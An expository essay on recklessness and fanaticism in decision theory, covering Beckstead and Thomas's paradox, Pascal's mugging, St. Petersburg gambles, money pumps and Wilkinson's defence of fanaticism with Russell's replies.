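# Recklessness and Fanaticism: Tiny Probabilities of Enormous Value

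## The paradox: every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive

Recklessness, in decision theory and ethics, is the view that any sure good, however great, is worth giving up for a chance, however small, of a good that is large enough, though still finite. Fanaticism is a nearly identical view. Recklessness follows from a very common way of weighing risks, but most people who meet it in the abstract find it absurd. Every way of avoiding it also has strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any theory of how good uncertain options are must be reckless, be "timid" (explained below), or violate transitivity, the principle that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

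In their example, a dying person holds a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years, which works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, or about 0.998. After n trades, the ticket promises 10^n years and works with probability 0.999^n. Each trade seems worth taking, because it offers ten times as much life and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. But after 693 trades, the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it promises 10^50,000 years, the chance that it works is below 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

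In decision theory, each ticket is a prospect, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Here the outcomes are getting the promised years and getting nothing. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If value is the number of happy years, the nth ticket has an expected value of 10^n × 0.999^n, or 9.99^n, so every trade multiplies the expected years by 9.99. Anyone who ranks prospects by expected years will therefore make every trade and end up with the last ticket, which has an expected value of about 10^49,978 years.

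A person might instead take expectations using a utility function, a numerical scale for outcomes that need not be proportional to their value. Suppose utility has a ceiling of 1 and each further hundred years halves the remaining distance to it. Then 100 years have a utility of 0.5, 200 years 0.75, and 1,000 years about 0.999. Someone with this utility function refuses the devil's fourth trade, because going from 1,000 to 10,000 years raises utility by slightly less than 0.1 percent, while the trade reduces the chance of getting the years by 0.1 percent.

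### The proof

The three properties need exact statements. In each of them a person who fails to get the payoff gets nothing.

- *Recklessness:* for any finite payoff x, and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure.
- *Timidity:* however strictly one defines a slight decrease in probability, there are a finite payoff x and positive probabilities p and q, with q only slightly below p, such that for every finite payoff y, getting x with probability p is no worse than getting y with probability q.
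- *Non-transitivity:* there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

A theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive must be reckless. Because it is not timid, there is some small cut in probability, say 0.1 percent, that a large enough payoff always makes up for. So for any payoff x received for sure, some larger payoff at probability 0.999 is better. After another 0.1 percent cut, some still larger payoff is better again. About 27,600 such cuts bring the probability down to one in a trillion, and more cuts bring it as low as anyone likes. Each prospect is better than the one before, so by transitivity the last is better than the first. However tiny the probability, the theory therefore ranks a chance of some finite payoff above x for sure.

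Beckstead and Thomas require that any standard for a slight cut in probability count all the probabilities in some interval around a given probability as close to it. This rules out the possibility that the permitted cuts shrink as the probability falls, so that the sequence approaches some threshold but never passes it. Once the sequence is near the supposed threshold, one slight cut reaches it and another goes below. The proof does not use expected value, and a parallel proof covers bad payoffs, with years of suffering in place of years of happy life.

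The best-known case against transitivity comes from Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* (2014), where a pain as bad as torture becomes slightly milder and much longer at each step until it is no worse than an extra mosquito bite a month. Temkin once concluded that transitivity fails, but now counts it as one of several attractive premises, at least one of which must be given up. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity and leave that option to the large literature on it, though they grant that their paradox is a fair reason to give the option more credence.

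Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for a slightly stronger principle than recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas define recklessness for one kind of payoff, measured from one fixed baseline, whereas Wilkinson's principle has to hold on every scale that represents the values. A scale of value has no natural zero or unit, and only the ratios between differences in value matter. The outcome numbered 0 may therefore already contain billions of happy lives, or a great deal of suffering. The distinction seldom affects the arguments, so the two words are interchangeable here except where it does. Neither principle is the same as an obsession with infinite payoffs, which ranks any chance of an infinite good above every finite good. A reckless person will still turn down a given finite prize if its probability is low enough.

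### Where the main theories fall

Expected value theory ranks prospects by their expected value, so it is reckless if and only if value has no upper limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a payoff is better than a certainty of x only if the payoff is worth more than a trillion times as much as x, and such a payoff always exists if value is unlimited. Total utilitarianism measures the goodness of an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, which has no upper limit, so it is reckless when combined with expected value theory.

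One could reply that value does have a ceiling. This has some appeal for the years of a single life, and Bernard Williams argued for a version of it, but it is much harder to believe about other people's lives. In *Summary*, a short account of the paradox, Francis changes the tickets so that each one saves ten times as many lives as the last, again at a slightly lower probability. Anyone who stops trading at some point must hold that saving ten times as many people is hardly any better.

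Expected utility theory allows a different answer, in which value grows without limit but the utility function that governs choices under risk does not. A utility function that rises more and more slowly can still be reckless. Suppose utility rises with the logarithm of the number of years, so that each tenfold increase adds about one unit. Someone with this utility function turns down the devil's 1,000th trade, but would accept it if the devil raised the payoffs faster. They would give up a sure 100 years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any payoff above 101^1,000,000,000,000 years, which is an enormous but finite number. Only a bounded utility function, one with a ceiling that no finite outcome can exceed, avoids recklessness, and it does so by being timid. As Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, the standard axioms of expected utility theory require bounded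 utilities, so timidity is the orthodox position in decision theory, though it fits badly with ethics.

A theory that allows for caution can still be reckless. The leading theory of this kind, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, keeps a utility function u for outcomes and adds a risk function r, which transforms probabilities. A cautious person's r gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a prospect. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, then getting y with probability p has the value r(p)u(y). Suppose p is one in a million and r is so cautious that r(p) is one in a trillion. If u has no upper limit, then for some y, u(y) is more than a trillion times u(x), and the one-in-a-million chance of y is better than x for sure. The same is true for any risk function, however cautious, unless r is exactly zero for some positive probabilities, which amounts to ignoring them.

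In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities. Kosonen lists thresholds that defenders of the idea have suggested. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, reasoning that a 56-year-old man has this chance of dying within a day and that reasonable people disregard it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton 1 in 2 quadrillion. The simple form of the proposal breaks down whenever every outcome is improbable. If a machine picks a number of years at random between 0 and 1, each exact number has probability zero, so no outcome is left to evaluate. A coin toss for ten happy years raises a similar problem, because those years could go in a great many slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Whether the toss is worth anything then depends on how finely one describes the prize.

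Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal with what they call tail discounting. This rule orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and sets a probability threshold. An outcome is in the upper tail if the chance of getting it or something better is below the threshold, and in the lower tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is below the threshold. The rule ranks prospects by their expected value outside the tails and uses the tails only to break ties. For the random fraction of a year, it now discounts only a small range of outcomes at each end, and how finely we describe the outcomes makes no difference.

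Applied to the devil's tickets, the theories come out like this:

| Theory | Version applied | First trade refused | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no ceiling | value = years | none | reckless |
| Expected utility, no bound | utility = log10(1 + years) | 1,000th | reckless |
| Expected utility, bounded | each 100 years halves the distance to 1 | 4th | timid |
| Risk-weighted utility, no bound | r(p) = p^2, utility = years | none | reckless |
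| Simple neglect of small probabilities | threshold of 1 in 10,000 | 9,206th | timid, where it gives a verdict |
| Tail discounting | threshold of 1 in 10,000 | 9,206th | timid |

The timid theories in the table reject long shots when the alternative is a sure thing. But Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that they do not always reject a small increase in a middling probability of enormous value. For example, a choice might raise someone's chance of 10^80 happy years from 50 percent to 50.001 percent. Because this increase is not near a tail of the distribution, tail discounting counts it in full, at 10^75 expected years, and ranks it above an extra 10^70 years for sure.

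Tarsney shows that a theory that refuses these trades as well would have cyclic preferences. Imagine three equally likely states of the world and a prospect that pays 4 in each, written (4, 4, 4). Add 1 in every state and subtract 4 in the first, which gives (1, 5, 5). Do the same for the second state to get (2, 2, 6), and for the third to get (3, 3, 3). Each step combines a sure improvement with a one-in-three chance of a larger loss. With a million states instead of three, the chance of the loss at each step would be one in a million, and a theory that always prefers sure improvements to small shifts in probability would rank each prospect above the one before. Yet the last prospect is worse than the first in every state. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that ignoring small probabilities similarly leads to either fanatical verdicts or cyclic preferences.

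### The price of refusing recklessness

Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept one of two other odd consequences. His argument relies on Scale Independence, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number.

If fanaticism is false, there is a small probability, say one in a trillion, and a value v, such that no finite value at that probability is better than getting v for sure. A big enough prize at one in a trillion may still be better than a smaller sure value, say v/1,000. But if we then multiply both values by 1,000, the sure value becomes v and the long shot is no longer better. The ranking has changed even though the probabilities and the ratio between the two values are the same.

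The alternative is that no prize at one in a trillion is better than any positive sure value, however small. Suppose we divide the range between one in a trillion and certainty into steps as fine as we like. If at every step some gain could make up for the slightly lower probability, we could scale these trades and chain them, as in the devil's sequence, until we reached a one-in-a-trillion prize better than the sure value. So there must be a step where no gain is enough. This means that there are two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that no amount of value at the lower is better than any amount at the higher.

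The first result is that bounded utility makes preferences depend on scale. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a fair coin. Prospect A gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Prospect B gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years are already close enough to the ceiling, A is better because it avoids the extra second of misery. With the utility function that halves the distance to 1 every hundred years, the additional 70 orders of magnitude add less than 2^−100,000,000 to utility. A second of misery, if it counts for about as much as a second of happiness, subtracts about two ten-billionths. Dividing all the durations by 10^10 reverses the ranking. Heads then gives one year in A and 10^70 years in B, the difference on tails is far less than a microsecond, and B is much better. This reversal doesn't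 require tiny probabilities. Kosonen notes that if utility has a floor as well as a ceiling, the possibility of one more person getting a lollipop can outweigh an equally likely possibility of vast numbers of additional unhappy lives.

This would be sensible for money or apples, since the hundredth apple is worth less than the first. But Wilkinson points out that the units here are units of value itself, and each further unit is by definition worth as much as the one before. Someone who thinks the value of extra years runs out can reply that ten times the years is not ten times the value, so the coin toss involves no change of scale. That reply depends on value having a ceiling, which is a weak claim for lives saved or for suffering. One could also hold that value has a natural unit, which would give "large" and "small" an absolute meaning, but Wilkinson regards this as an extra assumption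 with no independent support.

Theories that ignore small probabilities can satisfy Scale Independence, and so they have the jump instead. Under tail discounting, creating 10^80 lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher. People cannot estimate probabilities nearly that precisely, so near the threshold they would often not know which option the theory favours. A critic might answer that fanaticism has a jump too, since a prospect's worth can change enormously when its probability rises from zero to slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that the step from impossible to possible is a difference in kind, whereas two neighbouring positive probabilities differ only in degree.

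A vague threshold may soften this. Beckstead and Thomas mention the suggestion, which they trace to Martin Peterson, that the threshold could be vague, just as it is vague which long shots are objectionable. This would help with the complaint that any exact figure is arbitrary. With a sharp threshold of 0.00001, a chance of 0.000011 can still be better than any sure payoff, though it is hardly a more respectable bet than a chance of 0.00001. Nobody would have to name the exact pair of probabilities where the jump falls, either. But each way of making the threshold exact still puts a jump somewhere, so vagueness mostly just makes the jump harder to locate.

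Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, takes vagueness further and proposes that below some vague level of improbability people may disregard formal decision theory altogether. Richard Chappell objected in a comment that anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, with or without a formal theory. Schwitzgebel replied that it is reasonable not to commit in advance. Tarsney makes a related recommendation, that people who dislike fanaticism have gaps in their preferences and rank some long shots neither above nor below the safer option. Such gaps still count as timidity under Beckstead and Thomas's definition, which requires only that the safer prospect not be worse than the long shot. But this timidity is milder than a fixed preference for the safer ticket, because a person with a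 gap may either keep their ticket or take the devil's next one.

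## What recklessness implies: Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg gamble

The devil tells the dying person exactly how likely each ticket is to work. People who promise enormous rewards rarely state the odds, so the listener has to decide how much to believe them. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no evidence asks for a little money and promises an enormous reward or threatens an enormous harm. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth any finite sacrifice, although the stakes in the mugging are all finite.

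In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again. Yudkowsky was worried about a standard way of assigning initial probabilities, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its shortest description. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at about one in a million. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes very few bits to describe, so a threat can become vastly bigger while hardly becoming less probable.

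*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the case into a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times as much. Pascal replies that a promise of 20,000 livres is much harder to believe than a promise of 100.

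The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. He also says that he maximises expected utility and counts every happy day equally, and the two agree that the wallet is worth one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair deal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected surplus of nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

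Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to name the same probability for every promise the mugger might make. Once he does, recklessness implies that some finite promise is large enough for him to pay. Earlier he was lowering the probability as the offer grew, and recklessness alone does not imply that someone who keeps doing this will ever pay.

### How far to believe a large promise

Suppose the mugger promises Pascal N happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day, and Pascal ranks prospects by expected happy days. Whether he hands over the wallet depends on how fast his confidence that the mugger will deliver falls as N rises. The table compares two rules for this probability, 1/N² and 1/√N.

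| Days promised (N) | Expected days at probability 1/N² | Expected days at probability 1/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 10^18 | 10^−18 | 1,000,000,000 |

If Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger will keep a promise of N days is 1/N², the offer's expected value falls as N grows, and he keeps his wallet. If he thinks it is 1/√N, he pays, and does so more eagerly the more the mugger promises. The dividing line is 1/N, where every promise has an expected value of exactly one day.

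Other reckless theories imply a different threshold for paying the mugger. If the utility of N extra days is log10(1 + N), then a promise of a million days at probability 1/√N has an expected utility of 0.006, while one sure day has a utility of 0.3, so the sure day is better. In general, recklessness leads to paying the mugger only if the probability falls more slowly than the utility of the promise rises.

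One quick reply is that the mugger is just as likely to kill all those people if you do pay, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answers that the two probabilities would have to match to an absurd number of decimal places, and that what the mugger says is at least slight evidence for one of them. A more promising reply is that claims deserve proportionally less belief as their stakes grow. The economist Robin Hanson supported this by arguing that if N people exist, only a few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so the chance that you are one of those few is roughly 1/N. Kosonen points out that this argument doesn't cover a mugger who offers to prolong your own life, as in Bostrom's dialogue, because it is not so surprising for a person to have great control over their own future.

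Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objected that someone who follows Hanson's rule can become impossible to convince. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of 10^100) of lives, then tears open the sky to reveal the machinery that will do it. Someone who started at a probability of one in a googolplex would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence to take the offer seriously, and no human brain could receive that much. The same person would have to reject a well-tested theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, because the theory would give people on Earth too much influence.

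Yudkowsky found a partial answer. If the sight of the open sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/N to a billion/N. Multiplied by N lives, that is a billion lives in expectation, whatever N is. The person then pays the five dollars because of the evidence, not the size of the promise, but still feels practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this, and thought that someone who really saw the sky split open should conclude that their initial probability was wrong.

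Hanson's rule also isn't enough to give every action a definite expected utility. If an action has probability 1/N of affecting N people, for every number N, then each possibility adds one expected life at stake, and the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combined the rule with the older penalty for complicated hypotheses, but still described the problem as wide open. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying, but grants that someone this confident could still accept other long shots.

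Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, asks whether it helps to allow for one's own errors. In this sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that more muggers are about, and the two work out how Pascal should respond to the next one. Suppose half the muggers have a 10^−16 probability of being honest and half have 10^−20, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. The average probability is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger offers a reward worth 1.5 days according to Pascal's guess.

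If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days. At the average probability, this is worth 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth about 7,500 days at the same average probability, so he should plan to accept. He therefore refuses the muggers who seem relatively honest to him and pays the ones who seem most suspicious. Pascal objects that someone who knows their guesses are worthless should ignore them and use the average. Arnauld replies that real judgments about people are neither worthless nor reliable, so some of the problem remains.

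Russell also gives a reason to expect people to overestimate tiny probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 10^−15 and someone is equally likely to estimate 10^−14 or 10^−16. Their estimates average about five times the truth. So it makes sense to reduce the value placed on long shots, but only by a finite factor. In the simple case, Pascal should halve the value of an offer when his estimate is 10^−16. The deal in Bostrom's dialogue would still be worth about 50 days to him, so he should pay.

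None of this helps if the probability is known. In another dialogue, by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal repeated flips of a heavily biased coin. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years. If it ever lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, but the chance of this in 20 million flips is one in a googolplex. The expected gain is about 1,000 happy planets, and Pascal thinks this is an amazing offer, although accepting it almost certainly means a billion years of torture for everyone.

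### The St. Petersburg gamble

A single prospect can combine infinitely many long shots. The oldest example is the St. Petersburg gamble, which Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713 and his cousin Daniel published in 1738. In its usual form, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^n units if this happens on the nth flip. The chance of that is 1/2^n, so each possible prize adds exactly one unit to the expected value:

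1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Every prize is finite, and the player wins more than 1,000 units only about once in 500 games. Yet someone who maximises expected winnings would give up any finite amount to play. Nicolaus thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins.

Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less the more one already has. If utility is the logarithm of the winnings, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 4 units. But Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for any unbounded utility function, prizes that grow fast enough make the expected utility infinite. With logarithmic utility, prizes of 2^(2^n) are enough.

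All this depends on taking expectations, so one might blame expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas show that the trouble goes deeper, because recklessness is enough to build a similar gamble:

1. Take any payoff x₀, such as one happy year.
2. By recklessness, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure.
3. There is also a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and a payoff x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for sure. Continue in this way for every n.
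4. The generalised St. Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2^n chance of each payoff xₙ, starting with x₁.

For someone who ranks prospects by expected years, the sequence from x₀ could begin 1, 3, 13, 105 and 1,681 years. The numbers may differ for other reckless theories, but recklessness guarantees that suitable ones exist.

This gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. One of those outcomes is 105 years. A 1/16 chance of 1,681 years, with nothing otherwise, is slightly better than 105 years for sure. The gamble offers the same chance of 1,681 years, and something instead of nothing the rest of the time, so it is at least as good as the 1/16 chance alone. By transitivity, the gamble is better than 105 years for sure. The same reasoning works for any other outcome, using the next payoff in the sequence.

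The result brings recklessness into conflict with a pair of principles that both seem obvious:

- *Outcome-outcome dominance:* if A's outcome would be at least as good as B's no matter what happens, then A is at least as good as B.
- *Prospect-outcome dominance:* if A is better than each possible outcome of B, then A is better than B.

The argument used outcome-outcome dominance to show that the gamble is at least as good as one of its parts. If prospect-outcome dominance were also true, the gamble would have to be better than itself, which is impossible. A reckless theory that keeps transitivity must therefore give up one of the two principles. The oddity is easier to see with two separate copies of the gamble. Whatever the first one pays, its owner would rather have the unplayed second one, even though neither is better than the other before either is played.

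Beckstead and Thomas find outcome-outcome dominance the more compelling of the two, and consider the conflict a serious objection to recklessness. The main timid theories avoid this conflict. St. Petersburg gambles also raise problems for some of the principles Wilkinson uses to defend fanaticism.

Some philosophers accept the strange result. Beckstead and Thomas cite Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), who hold in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that reasonable utility functions may be unbounded. They reach this view through puzzles about infinite decisions, which they use to show that "Dutch book" arguments have no force in infinite cases. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. On this approach, reasoning that is sound for finitely many possibilities can fail for infinitely many, so a gamble that is better than every one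 of its possible outcomes is surprising but not a sign of irrationality. This position is coherent, but it means giving up prospect-outcome dominance in cases where nothing seems to matter except how good the outcomes are.

### From recklessness to infinity obsession

Giving up prospect-outcome dominance does not solve another problem, which arises once infinite payoffs are possible. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness, though it concerns only finite payoffs, leads to infinity obsession, which puts any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite one. The argument has three steps:

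1. By recklessness, for any finite payoff x and positive probability p, some finite payoff y with probability p is better than x for sure.
2. An infinite payoff is better than y, so an infinite payoff with probability p is at least as good as y with probability p.
3. By transitivity, an infinite payoff with probability p is better than x for sure.

Step 2 uses outcome-outcome dominance. Denying that infinite payoffs are possible does not fully solve the problem. The generalised St. Petersburg gamble is better than any finite payoff in its sequence. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, given a slightly stronger dominance principle, a reckless theory will rank any chance of playing such a gamble above any guaranteed finite payoff.

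They test infinity obsession on a case set in the far future. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, though not certain, that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. They are right. They can spend their vast resources on an extremely good but finite utopia, or on research into infinite payoffs. Infinity-obsessed people would probably put nearly everything into the research. As it kept failing, they would grow surer that it was hopeless, but they would continue until they were completely certain.

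It's less clear how infinity obsession would change what we should do today. Beckstead and Thomas consider the reply that helping our descendants to survive and flourish could benefit an enormous but finite number of people, and would also put civilisation in the best position to find an infinite payoff if there is one. The best action might then be much the same whether or not we count infinite payoffs.

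They accept that the overlap may be large, but answer that the reasons for acting would still be strange. The main reason to prevent climate change might be that it raises the chance of someone achieving infinite value, and the much more likely benefits to future generations would hardly count. Similarly, the main reason not to smoke might be the chance of living long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration. The overlap can also disappear, as it does for the people choosing between research and utopia.

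### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of choices that each look right to the person making them but together leave that person paying for something they could have had for free. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen (2025) describes one that works against someone with unbounded utilities. The person owns a ticket for an improved St. Petersburg gamble, which pays one unit more than the ordinary one whatever happens.

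Once the person learns what the ticket pays, they will be offered a new ordinary gamble in exchange for their winnings plus $100. They will accept, because any finite prize is worse than an unplayed gamble. Before they learn the result, they can pay $50 to prevent this offer. They know that if they don't, they will end up with an ordinary gamble and $100 less. Paying the $50 leaves them with a better gamble and more money, so they pay. But they could have kept the ticket and all their money by turning down both offers.

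Arntzenius and colleagues would not count this against unbounded utilities, because they argue that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads people to disaster only when they cannot commit to a plan in advance. A person who could commit for free to keeping the ticket would lose nothing in this case. This reply requires a sharp distinction between a bad rule and a lack of willpower, and critics of unbounded utilities can reply that a rational person should not need protection from their own later choices.

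People who discount small probabilities face money pumps too, and Kosonen regards one of them as a difficult challenge for that approach. It relies on the fact that an extra element of chance can push a probability below the threshold for being ignored. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and a person prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion happy years to one year for sure. They will face this choice only if a 1 in 20 event happens first. Before the event, the long shot has a 1 in 20,000 chance, so they ignore it and prefer to plan on taking the one year. But if the event happens, they will pay to switch to the long shot. They may therefore pay a fee in advance to prevent the switch, although they could have stuck to their plan for free. Expected utility theory with a bounded utility function avoids both pumps, which favours that kind of timidity.

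### Doubts about intuition

A defender of recklessness can reply that intuitions about such cases are weak evidence, because nobody can picture 10^50,000 years of life. Beckstead and Thomas cite experiments by the psychologists Baron and Greene on how poorly intuition handles large numbers of people, and Russell cites work by Slovic and colleagues on biases in estimating small risks. Wilkinson also appeals to psychological evidence. In realistic cases, someone promised 10^18 happy days by a stranger would also naturally suspect a trick or a hallucination, and this suspicion may affect their judgment of the prospect itself. If the probabilities were clearly stated and deceit were impossible, taking the long shot might be reasonable.

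This reply has some force against the mere intuition that the devil's last ticket is a bad deal, and against the mugging, where distrust explains much of our reluctance. It also weakens the objection to infinite research, which relies on a judgment about a tiny chance of an unimaginable payoff. It does not affect the conflict between the dominance principles or the money pump against unbounded utilities, because neither depends on picturing huge numbers or on intuitions about tiny probabilities. Dismissing them requires arguing that gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes are a poor guide to ordinary finite choices, and Kosonen leaves that question open.

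## Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism and the replies to it

Wilkinson begins with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one person from dying of malaria, or on speculative research, which will almost certainly achieve nothing. But there is a tiny chance that the research will show how to do what the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested and run minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. In that case, infinitely many blissful lives will follow.

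Expected value theory favours the research even at a 1 in 10^100 chance of success, if each extra life adds the same value. The few philosophers who accept such verdicts have mostly done so because the theory requires it. Wilkinson argues from weaker principles, which someone who rejects the theory might still accept. The main one is stochastic dominance. If prospect A is at least as likely as prospect B to reach every given level of value, then A is at least as good as B, and if A is also more likely to reach some level, A is better. This principle allows people to be cautious about risk. The principle also extends fanaticism to the infinite stakes of Dyson's Wager, just as recklessness led to infinity obsession.

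Wilkinson also answers two arguments against fanaticism. Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value makes sense in the long run, when wins and losses average out, but that a human life is too short for extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for choices about one's own life. But he replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if enough of them take such bets, some will win.

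Nicholas Smith argues that nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets people ignore outcomes with probability zero must also let them ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need the same leeway for imprecision. If people may ignore outcomes with probabilities below one in a million, and that threshold need not be exact, they may also ignore those below two in a million, then three, and eventually every outcome.

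Two of the paper's four positive arguments are the sequence of trades and the dilemma about scale described earlier. The other two concern events that nobody's choice can affect. They have drawn the most detailed criticism, which Russell (2023) makes in *On two arguments for fanaticism*. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) also reply to the paper in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*.

### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

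The Egyptology argument adapts an objection that Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised against the average view in population ethics. On that view, the value of an outcome is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The corresponding principle for prospects is separability, on which adding the same unaffected background, certain or uncertain, to two prospects never changes which is better.

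In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson derives fanaticism from separability, stochastic dominance and transitivity. In the example below, X and Y are prospects someone can choose between today, and B is the uncertain number of happy lives in ancient Egypt.

| Happy lives | State 1 (50%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
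| X + B | 1,010 | 0 | 0 |
| Y + B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

X is better than Y by stochastic dominance, because it gives a higher chance of more lives. By separability, X + B is then better than Y + B. So a 50 percent chance of 1,010 lives is better than a 51 percent chance of 10 lives.

The same reasoning works for any starting probability and any number of lives. Some larger payoff always makes up for a slightly lower probability, so timidity is false. Together with transitivity, this implies fanaticism. Anyone who denies fanaticism but keeps the other two principles must therefore let some choices depend on what may have happened on the Nile.

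Beckstead and Thomas give a parallel argument in which the background is a distant galaxy, and Wilkinson adapts the table from theirs. They appeal to intuitions about particular cases without assuming that separability holds in general.

### The problem with separability

If only the number of happy lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true. Russell shows this by adapting a proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which Zachary Goodsell had applied to population ethics.

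The proof uses three new prospects, W, X and Y. W is the St. Petersburg gamble with happy lives as prizes, so it gives 2^n lives with probability 1/2^n. X and Y each give 2^n − 1 lives with the same probabilities. W is better than both X and Y by stochastic dominance.

The next comparison is between getting W both here and in a distant galaxy (W + W) and getting X here and Y there (X + Y). The same coin flips determine the outcome of both copies of W. By separability, W + W is better than X + W, because W is better than X, and X + W is better than X + Y, because W is better than Y. So W + W is better than X + Y.

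But the probabilities of X and Y do not determine which flips lead to which outcomes. Russell adds a bonus coin. If it lands heads, X gives one life, and Y gives one fewer than twice the number of lives W gives. If it lands tails, their outcomes are swapped. X and Y each still give one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8, and so on.

| Bonus coin, and flip on which the first heads comes | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
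|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 1st | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads, 2nd | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads, 3rd | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails, 1st | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails, 2nd | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails, 3rd | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The pattern continues for later flips. X + Y always gives exactly as many lives as W + W, so W + W cannot be better.

One could keep separability by rejecting stochastic dominance, but then it would matter morally which coin decides an outcome, even when the odds are the same, and Russell finds this untenable. One could also deny that only the number of lives matters. If the value of each galaxy has an upper limit, extra lives in one galaxy cannot always make up for lives lost in another, and the counterexample fails. But total value then has an upper limit too, so fanaticism is false. Russell proves that, given stochastic dominance and some modest assumptions,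 full separability rules out fanaticism.

A fanatic might therefore apply separability only to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This version is consistent with stochastic dominance, and it still supports the argument about Egypt, where the background has only two possible outcomes. But the reason for believing separability is that distant events seem irrelevant, and they seem just as irrelevant when they have infinitely many possible outcomes. Wilkinson shares this worry, and adds that our actual uncertainty about the past may well cover infinitely many possible values.

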